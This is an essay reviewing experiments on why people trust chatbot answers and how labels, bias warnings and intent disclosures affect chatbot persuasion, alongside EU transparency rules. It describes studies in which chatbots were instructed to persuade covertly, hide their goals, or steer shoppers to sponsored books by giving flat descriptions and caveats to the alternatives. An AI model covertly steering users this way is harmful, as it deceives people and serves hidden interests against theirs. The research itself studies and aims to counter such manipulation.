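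In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short, scholarly-sounding texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were made up, including one about a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. When participants had only the text, they rated the made-up texts 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

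Zhang and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", but every text in the experiment was fluent. Participants might have done just as badly with clumsy prose, because the researchers had excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. In this comparison, the true text was always the one about quantum computing, so the topic could also have affected the ratings.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to varying the style. Readers saw either original scientific texts or versions that had passed from one AI to another many times. They found the AI versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but their intentions to act on the information did not rise to match. The rewriting may have changed the content as well as the style, so polish might not fully explain the result.

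### Confident and hedged answers

Confidence is a useful cue among people because being confidently wrong is embarrassing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but, when they turned out to be wrong, lost more credibility than speakers who had hedged.

How confident a chatbot sounds often doesn't match how accurate it is. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers. In Ulmer and colleagues' own analysis of five commercial models, the relationship between confident wording and correct answers ranged from perfect to negative. Users can't tell from the wording whether a chatbot's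 confidence is a good cue to its accuracy or a misleading one.

Users seem to respond to confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers and that hedging lowers it. An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether hedging can make people more discerning. The researchers added hedges only to the messages from an AI partner that they knew were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

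When the AI's own uncertainty estimate determined where the hedges went, 29 fell on wrong messages and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong messages fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct messages fell by a similar amount, but neither drop was statistically significant. People can evidently use a hedge that marks errors reliably, so Maynard's hypothesis doesn't mean that every cue from a machine is useless. Developers could make hedging informative again by tying it more closely to mistakes.

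### A warmer chatbot with the same answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested warmth by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. One question asked which animals were the first non-primates to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants got plain answers, and the others got the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!"

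After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers found that participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Warmth had a similar effect on agreement with correct answers, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot's warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with it in general, without making them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

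Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked the answers. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Eighty-two consulted sites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never did. If warmth had worked by making people less watchful, we might have expected them to check less, but it may have affected only how they weighed what they found. Participants also rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the plain one, at 5.66 out of 7 against 4.78.

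Maynard argues that people fail to discount a chatbot's cues partly because they can't see how little effort the cues take to produce. When they can see this, they do discount warmth, at least from one another. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people judged the sender of a message as less warm when the message was labeled as written with AI help. But Yazan and colleagues' participants knew they were reading a chatbot's answers, and the warmth still influenced them. Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not remind people how little effort its kindness takes, or they may enjoy the kindness and agree more readily.

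The experiments on warmth and hedging test parts of Maynard's hypothesis directly, because the researchers changed one feature and measured what people accepted. Fluency, responsiveness and apparent disinterest still need similar tests that keep the facts the same. To show that machines are a special case, experimenters would also have to compare a chatbot with an equally fluent or friendly person. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison for flattery and found that it swayed people about as much when they thought a person had written it. This is some evidence against the idea that people are worse at resisting flattery from a machine.

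The central claim, that vigilance itself falls, is harder to test, because people who agree with an answer may have considered it carefully. Reading times might help. Kubsch cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when the instructions were to ignore the contradiction. If vigilance falls with chatbots, readers should slow down less at such claims when they believe a chatbot wrote the text.

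### Learning to discount the cues

Maynard himself raises the objection that much of our vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may become sceptical of chatbots too, possibly much faster.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters for them, and employers adapted. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell further among employers who had recently hired somebody for similar work. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

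Chatbot users are in a worse position than the employers to learn to rely less on fluency. The average job attracted about 50 bids, so an employer could see many letters become well tailored at once, whereas a chatbot user usually sees one answer at a time. Employers also had another cue to use, but a user who learns to ignore fluency still needs another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Because employers couldn't see who had used the tool, tailoring lost value even for workers who had written their own letters.

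Maynard accepts that repeated errors could teach users to be sceptical, provided they notice the errors and blame the chatbot for them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's answers about gardening, maths and medicine, then learned which were correct. Their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. This shows that people react to errors when somebody points them out. But participants gave these ratings after learning whether each answer was correct, so the ratings don't show that they became better at judging the next one.

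Using chatbots often may help people catch a chatbot's mistakes in one way and hinder them in another. Yazan and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often tended to know more about them and also to trust them more. When the chatbot was wrong, greater knowledge was associated with choosing the right answer and greater trust with choosing the wrong one. A frequent user who rarely discovers the chatbot's mistakes could easily gain more trust than skill.

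### Fluent and usually right

Chatbots are often right, so a user who believes their fluent answers may often be right too. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions for their experiment because newer models could answer most of the questions that earlier models got wrong. Fluency may also help users choose between models, if those that write best also tend to be the most accurate.

Fluency doesn't help users decide which of a chatbot's answers to believe if all the answers are equally fluent. Suppose such a chatbot is right 95% of the time. Because of that record, a user should give each answer a 95% chance of being right, but she can't use fluency to spot the 5% that are wrong. Those errors may matter a lot in medicine, where physicians in one audit that Kubsch cites judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. Users of a more accurate chatbot also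 have fewer errors to learn from, so they may be less prepared for the ones that remain.

### Whose disinterest?

The company that deploys a language model has interests, even if the model itself has "no interests". Maynard acknowledges this and limits his hypothesis to chatbots that developers design to be genuinely useful. That limit is hard to apply because many commercial chatbots are useful and also earn money for somebody.

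The company's interests also affect whether a cue is misleading. A chatbot's apparent disinterest is misleading if somebody pays for its recommendations, though its fluency is real either way.

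## What changes when people are told a chatbot's purpose or bias

Users usually can't see whose interests a chatbot's answers serve, but somebody could tell them. The simplest disclosure is an AI-identity label, which only identifies the speaker as an AI or the text as AI-generated. An intent disclosure also explains what the operator has set the chatbot up to achieve, and how.

European law relies mainly on telling people that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know this since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this should help people avoid relying too much on such systems and adjust their trust in what they read. It can do so only if learning that the speaker is a machine gives people a reason to judge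 what it says differently.

### One chatbot with three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of notice in the last week of July 2026. Each of their 1,500 UK participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, then rated it again. The researchers used 60 policies on which chatbots had changed people's minds relatively easily in an earlier UK experiment. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

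One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that they were talking to an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw a longer version of the card, which added the position the chatbot would argue for, the kinds of evidence it would use and its instruction to hide its goal. Their banner also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

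| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI-identity label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| Label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI-identity label had no detectable effect on persuasion. Because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They had set that threshold beforehand at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for participants' starting opinions, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The label also made practically no difference to how warmly participants felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

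The intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half. Participants who saw it were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, by 0.49 points. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model predicts this pattern when people recognise a persuasion attempt. But participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so the experiment can't show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in opinion.

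Even without a disclosure, participants scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness of the persuasion attempt, slightly above the middle of the scale, so many had apparently noticed by the end that the chatbot was arguing for something. The disclosure may have helped partly by alerting people before they heard the arguments.

This effect is much clearer than the one researchers have found when human advisers disclose a conflict of interest. One possible reason is that human advisers who knew about the disclosure gave more biased advice, while this chatbot argued the same way whatever notice people had seen. A real campaign would know about its own notice and could rewrite the chatbot's instructions to compensate.

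The effect might also be smaller in practice because the disclosure revealed an instruction to hide the chatbot's goal, which may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. A campaign that had to disclose its purpose would have little reason to keep such an instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they can't tell which part made the difference. They also point out that the effect could wear off as people get used to seeing the disclosure, and that people outside an experiment could ignore the chatbot.

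### Why AI identity informs so little

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still said, when asked, that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label. Most participants already knew what the label would have told them, so it gave them no reason to respond differently.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed to reduce persuasion when readers were unsure who had written a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw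 no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (margin of error about ±1.8 points). Messages with the AI label persuaded people about one point less than those with the human label, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The AI label significantly reduced persuasion compared with the human label only among older participants.

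Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that calling the AI an "expert" may have offset any distrust of machines. A label without that word might have a larger effect. They collected their data in 2024, and attitudes toward AI may have changed since.

A conversation gives people more chance to judge the speaker than a single message does, but Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. A chatbot then argued against the belief for two rounds. Participants read that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert".

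Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and the supposed expert. An "expert" could be an AI, and 21% of participants in that group suspected it was. But 45% clearly described their partner as human, and excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded people with facts and evidence, and that people didn't have to see it as impartial to be persuaded.

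An AI-identity label also leaves out what the speaker gains if the listener believes the claim, which the listener needs to know in Oktar and colleagues' model. The same label would apply to a chatbot that a charity had instructed to give balanced advice and to one that a campaign had instructed to argue for a tax cut.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI does seem to affect some conversations. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants who knew it was an AI became about 7 points less confident in the theory, compared with about 13 points for those who believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. Participants who believed their partner was human also rated that partner as more neutral than the AI group did, the opposite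 of what the machine heuristic predicts.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health questions, and perhaps warier of it in general than when Boissin and colleagues ran their study. They left out 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, which makes the two groups harder to compare, although several checks gave the same result. The study suggests that a chatbot can gain influence by posing as a person. It can't show the effect of adding a label to an unlabelled chatbot, because no group received the chatbot's arguments without information about the speaker.

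Earlier studies also gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, and another in which the label made little difference. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't reliably predict whether it changes their opinions.

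### Warnings about political bias

Unlike an identity label, a bias warning indicates which way the speaker is likely to lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone.

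Before the conversation, one group saw no warning, and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. In the other two groups, Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the Republican Party, and Republicans read that it leaned toward the Democratic Party. For one of these two groups, the researchers strengthened the warning with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

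Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general caution barely changed this. Agreement fell by 0.93 points with the shorter warning about the opposing party, which is 23% less persuasion, and by 0.86 points with the stronger one, which is 28% less. The margins of error are wide, at 9% to 35% for the shorter warning and 16% to 40% for the stronger one. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the effect depended on how strongly participants supported their party, how much they said they knew about the topic or how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

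The general caution, like the AI-identity label, didn't help people decide which claims to doubt. A reader who learns only that a chatbot may be biased can't tell whether its answer is too favourable to rent control or not favourable enough.

DiGiuseppe and Robison examined what participants wrote to check whether the warnings had worked by making people stop listening. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or lost interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also disagreed more often after the intent disclosure, and they wrote slightly more messages. In both experiments, being told about the chatbot's purpose or bias seems to have made people engage more critically with what it wrote.

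But in this experiment the chatbot was defending the experts' consensus, so a warning that made people harder to persuade also made them less likely to correct their mistakes. Among participants who had strongly agreed with a mistaken belief, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the stronger warning slightly lowered participants' trust in AI chatbots generally and made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. People who respond to a warning like this may therefore miss useful corrections from other chatbots too.

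The warnings also show how accurate information can mislead. Democrats in the stronger-warning group read that Altman had donated $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans in that group read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. Both statements were true, and both groups then talked to the same model with the same instructions. The researchers' choice of facts gave people on each side a reason to think that the chatbot favoured the other.

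Participants who checked motives carefully would also have considered what the chatbot was arguing. Suppose a Democrat who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves is warned that ChatGPT leans right, and ChatGPT then argues that she is wrong. A right-wing speaker would have little reason to make that argument, so the warning should make it more convincing, as when a criminal argues for stronger law enforcement. But the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers took account of whether the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. This suggests that participants distrusted the chatbot as a whole rather than working out which claims its supposed bias would favour. The evidence is rough, because beliefs about topics such as trade deficits don't divide neatly between the parties.

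### Is the remaining persuasion a mistake?

People who read the intent disclosure still moved 6.3 points toward the chatbot's position, and those who read the stronger bias warning still changed their minds about three-quarters as much as people who read no warning. A listener who learns that a speaker wants to persuade her has less reason to take his word for something, but she shouldn't necessarily ignore his arguments, which may still be sound. These results therefore don't necessarily show that people's motive checks were too weak.

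In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an automated fact-checking system identified 12,681 factual claims in the chatbot's messages and rated 95.7% of them accurate. If participants changed their minds because they learned relevant facts, some of that change was reasonable, whatever the campaign's goal.

Accurate facts can mislead if the speaker selects them. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on a policy. Six favour the policy if it is good, and only four do if it is bad. A listener starts out thinking the policy is equally likely to be good or bad, then hears three facts in its favour.

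If a neutral speaker picked the three facts at random, all three would be favourable one time in six for a good policy and one time in thirty for a bad one. The listener should therefore become 83% confident that the policy is good. A campaigner who mentions only favourable facts can find three whether the policy is good or bad. If the listener knows he is doing this, she should stay at 50%, even though everything he told her is true.

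In real debates, some facts matter more than others, and a campaigner with a good case will usually have stronger facts to offer. A listener can learn something from the quality of his best arguments, particularly if she already knows what the other side would say. So she should discount a one-sided presentation, but often shouldn't ignore it entirely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did discount it, but their experiment can't show whether a shift of 6.3 points was too large, too small or about right.

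A better test would have the same chatbot argue for a policy with some people and against it with others, after telling both groups what it was doing. If it moved both groups equally far in opposite directions, their opinions would depend on which side they had heard rather than on which side had the better case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had the chatbot argue only one position on each policy, and many policy questions have no agreed answer to compare with people's final opinions.

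In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants' beliefs can be compared with the consensus among economists. If that consensus is right, the persuasion that remained after the warnings mostly improved people's beliefs, and the additional discount made them less accurate. Participants still had an understandable reason to discount the advice, because they had just read that the chatbot was biased against their side.

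The increase in counterarguing is also hard to evaluate. DiGiuseppe and Robison think it fits motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend a conclusion that suits their party. But a careful person would also question a speaker more after learning that the speaker was biased. Experimenters could distinguish the two by giving people strong and weak arguments. Careful scrutiny should mainly make the weak arguments less persuasive, whereas people defending their party should resist both.

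### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 requires little of an ordinary chatbot's provider. Under the European Commission's non-binding interpretation, the provider must tell people that they are talking to an AI by the start of the interaction. One prominent notice will usually be enough, though providers may need to add reminders where the risk of misleading people is higher, such as in financial or health advice. If a user asks what the chatbot is, it must say that it is an AI. Providers can leave out the notice only if an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were talking to an AI.

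Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are strong evidence that such a notice won't make people less open to persuasion when they already know they are talking to a chatbot, as a user who opens ChatGPT to ask about credit cards does. The notice can still be useful to people who don't know, such as someone who receives a message from an AI agent with a human name. Ballot and colleagues' experiment suggests that without the notice, a chatbot could gain credibility by passing for a person.

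The Commission's guidance is more demanding for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. They should disclose who they are acting for as well as that they are AI. If a bank's agent contacted a customer about a credit card, she would learn that it represented the bank and could be suspicious of its recommendation. This disclosure helps less when the agent works for the customer but the company that runs it earns a commission on what she buys. The agent could truthfully say it was acting for her without mentioning the commission.

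A rule requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose would also have to specify who discloses it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot, and the provider can build that notice into its product once. But if thousands of businesses use the chatbot, the provider may not know what each one wants it to achieve, so the businesses would have to disclose that themselves. EU consumer law already forbids them to mislead customers about a product's main characteristics, and the AI Act leaves that law in place.

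### What the rules on political advertising add

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think political advertising law offers a better model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) requires every political advertisement to carry a clear statement that it is one. People must also be able to see who sponsored it, who ultimately controls the sponsor, any election or law it concerns, and whether the advertiser used targeting techniques. A separate notice gives further details, such as how much money the providers of advertising services received. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

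This information is closer to what people need to check a speaker's motives. People who know that a message is a political advertisement can expect it to be one-sided, and the sponsor's name may help them work out which side it favours. Neither experiment tested this kind of label, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure described the chatbot's instructions, which the regulation doesn't require, and left out the sponsor, which it does. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, adding information about the head of the company to the warning reduced persuasion only slightly further. A sponsor's name might therefore add little for people who already know which way a chatbot leans, but it could matter more to those who don't.

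It is also unclear how far the regulation could apply to chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that it doesn't govern them. But the regulation defines political advertising broadly, to include messages spread "by any means" that are likely and designed to influence an election or a new law. A campaign's chatbot could arguably fit that definition. If regulators or courts agreed, EU countries couldn't require an additional intent disclosure for such chatbots, because the regulation bars national transparency rules for political advertising. A chatbot that promotes credit cards for purely commercial reasons would fall outside the definition.

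A disclosure requirement would affect well-meaning organisations too. Participants who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could therefore lose influence and goodwill by disclosing this purpose, even if all the chatbot's claims were accurate.

### When the disclosure is false

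Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that an intent disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Their results also suggest why a campaign might lie. It may lose about half its influence if it discloses its chatbot's purpose, but none if it describes the chatbot as a neutral source of information and nobody finds out. A reassuring but false notice could increase trust, though neither experiment tested one.

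Political advertising law addresses this problem by making sponsors responsible for the accuracy of what they declare. Publishers that find missing or incorrect information must try to correct it, and must withdraw the advertisement if they can't do so promptly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly argue that disclosures about a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to auditing.

Auditing a chatbot would be harder than checking who paid for a poster. An inspector could read the chatbot's system prompt, but the operator could change it the next day, and a preference that came from training wouldn't appear there. The inspector would also have to test what the chatbot recommends, as Wu and colleagues did. An ordinary user can't do that, so she would have to trust whoever wrote or checked the disclosure before using it to decide how far to trust the chatbot.

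## What people notice when the purpose is hidden or only labelled

An operator may disclose nothing about its chatbot's purpose, or only label a product "Sponsored". Users then have to work out from the conversation whether the chatbot is steering them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how often shoppers manage this and how much a label helps.

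### Five ways to promote a book

In January and February 2026, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s and cost $7.40 on average. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

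Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored. For one group, it showed the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. For three other groups, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The first of these groups saw no notice. The second read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. For the third, the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

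| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no notice | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Persuasive chatbot, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

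People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page did not pick one significantly more often than that, and people using the neutral chatbot did not pick one significantly more often than those using the search page. Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference unless it had been told to sell, in which case all five models were about equally effective. Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between models, perhaps because their prompt only encouraged the chatbot to favour sponsors.

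Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbots nearly always described sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language, which they rarely used for other books, and wrote an average of 67 more words about the sponsored ones. The chatbots seldom made outright false claims. The tactics most closely linked to participants choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats to the other four books and describing them in flat, minimal terms. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. But if these tactics did work, they would be hard to spot, because a dull description looks much the same whether the book is dull or the chatbot is promoting a different one.

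### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who reported any then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. With the persuasive chatbot and no notice, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80% of the books they picked out were sponsored. So the people who noticed bias were usually right about which books were favoured, but more than three-quarters of participants noticed none.

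Even 22.3% may slightly overstate how many people noticed the bias. Among people who used the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24% of the books they picked out were sponsored, close to what guessing would produce. Some people apparently suspect bias in any shopping site. When the chatbot hid its intent, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6%, which was not reliably different from the search page.

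Hiding the intent also cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot led 39 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book, and 11 more reported bias. The chatbot that hid its intent led 18 more to choose a sponsored book, and only 3 more reported bias. Fewer people noticed bias mainly because this chatbot did less to steer them. For example, it largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. An operator who fears discovery may accept that trade, particularly if customers would leave if they found out.

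### Were people unhappy with their books?

Participants could swap their chosen book for a dollar. People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. They were also about as confident that the book suited them and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with the recommendation would have readily given up the book.

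The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap again. The share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept their book the first time still kept it after learning about the sponsorship.

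I would not read too much into that loyalty, one might say, because the books meant little to most participants.

About two-thirds took the dollar over a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot study that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Someone who cares so little which book she gets loses almost nothing by accepting a sponsor's choice, and has little reason to look for a motive behind it. The sponsored books were also as good as the rest. A chatbot that used the same techniques to steer people toward payday loans could do far more harm.

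### What the "Sponsored" label left out

Without the warning and labels, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. But that range excludes the fall of about 19 points needed to halve the chatbot's advantage over the search page. The comparison is also weaker because the group without labels took part in January and the group with labels in February, so people were not assigned to the groups purely at random.

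Even with the warning and labels, 60% of the book buyers reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the notices. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* describes a German experiment by Laura König and colleagues in which people read a short text about nutrition. When the text carried a note that ChatGPT had written it, only about 42% of readers later reported that it had named any source. Other book buyers may have seen the labels but not considered openly declared promotion to be "bias". In that case, the question would underestimate how many people recognized the promotion.

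The labels' weak effect seems surprising given Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing intent halved political persuasion. The effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias was somewhere in between.

| Notice | What it told people | Reduction in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-identity label | They were talking to an AI | None detectable |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | The chatbot would promote some products, and which ones | 15%, possibly due to chance |
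| Warning of political bias | The chatbot leaned toward the party they opposed | 23% to 28% |
| Intent disclosure | What the chatbot would argue for, how, and that it would hide its goal | About 50% |

The 15% is the fall of 5.7 points divided by the persuasive chatbot's 38.8-point advantage over the search page. Reductions were larger after notices that revealed more about the chatbot's aims, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that the pattern may be a coincidence. No experiment has shown which differences matter, so the following explanations are conjectures.

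Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. The intent disclosure instead described the arguments themselves, including the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. The drop in kept books after the debriefing fits this explanation, since it was as large among people who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't. Even those who had seen the labels seem to have learned something new from the debriefing.

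The label's position may also have mattered. Because it appeared beside the sponsored book, people had a reason to doubt the chatbot's praise for that book but no obvious reason to doubt its caveats about the other four, even though the caveats were more closely linked to what people chose. A few chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People's prior views could explain part of the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had already rated the policy before the chatbot began to argue, so anyone who distrusted the chatbot could keep their original rating. The book buyers had to choose something and had probably never heard of some of the books on offer, so if they ignored the chatbot's advice, they might have had little other information to help them choose.

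The two experiments also measured influence differently, so the same amount of suspicion could look larger in one than in the other. Suppose a reader would give each of five unfamiliar novels 5 out of 10. The chatbot's praise raises her rating of the sponsored novel to 7, and she chooses it. If a label makes her discount the praise by half, she gives the novel 6 and still chooses it. Researchers who recorded only her choice would conclude that the label had no effect. If they had asked for ratings, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, they would have found that it halved the chatbot's influence. The label would have changed her choice only if she had already rated another novel above 6.

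The effect of the stakes is harder to guess. A free book gives people little reason to be careful, but they also lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. They may have been warier about politics because they dislike the idea of somebody manipulating their opinions, whereas most people are used to shops promoting products. The hidden goal that the intent disclosure revealed may also have sounded more sinister than sponsorship.

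Researchers could separate these explanations by giving book buyers a proper intent disclosure, such as a warning that the chatbot will praise sponsored books and play down the others. Participants could also rate all five books, which would show whether the warning had made them more sceptical even if it didn't change their choice.

The results apply most directly to promotion inside a chatbot's answers. When a labelled advertisement appears separately from the answer, as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT, users can skip it and still read advice that the advertiser didn't shape. For this reason, Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals. They also propose independent audits of chatbots' instructions.

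### A chatbot with a party line

People may find political bias easier to recognise than a sponsored recommendation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to do two tasks with a chatbot's help. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5-turbo, to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and didn't tell participants that it might be biased.

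In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, learned more about them from the chatbot, then gave their opinions again. The topics included covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a US law on wildlife trade. In the other task, participants played a city mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed its feedback and submitted a final version.

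The chatbot influenced people even when its politics opposed theirs. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Compared with members of their own party who used the neutral version, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to topics that conservatives usually support, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one became less favourable to them.

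On the topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had no partisan instructions but still moved people in both parties in a liberal direction, which may have left little room for further movement.

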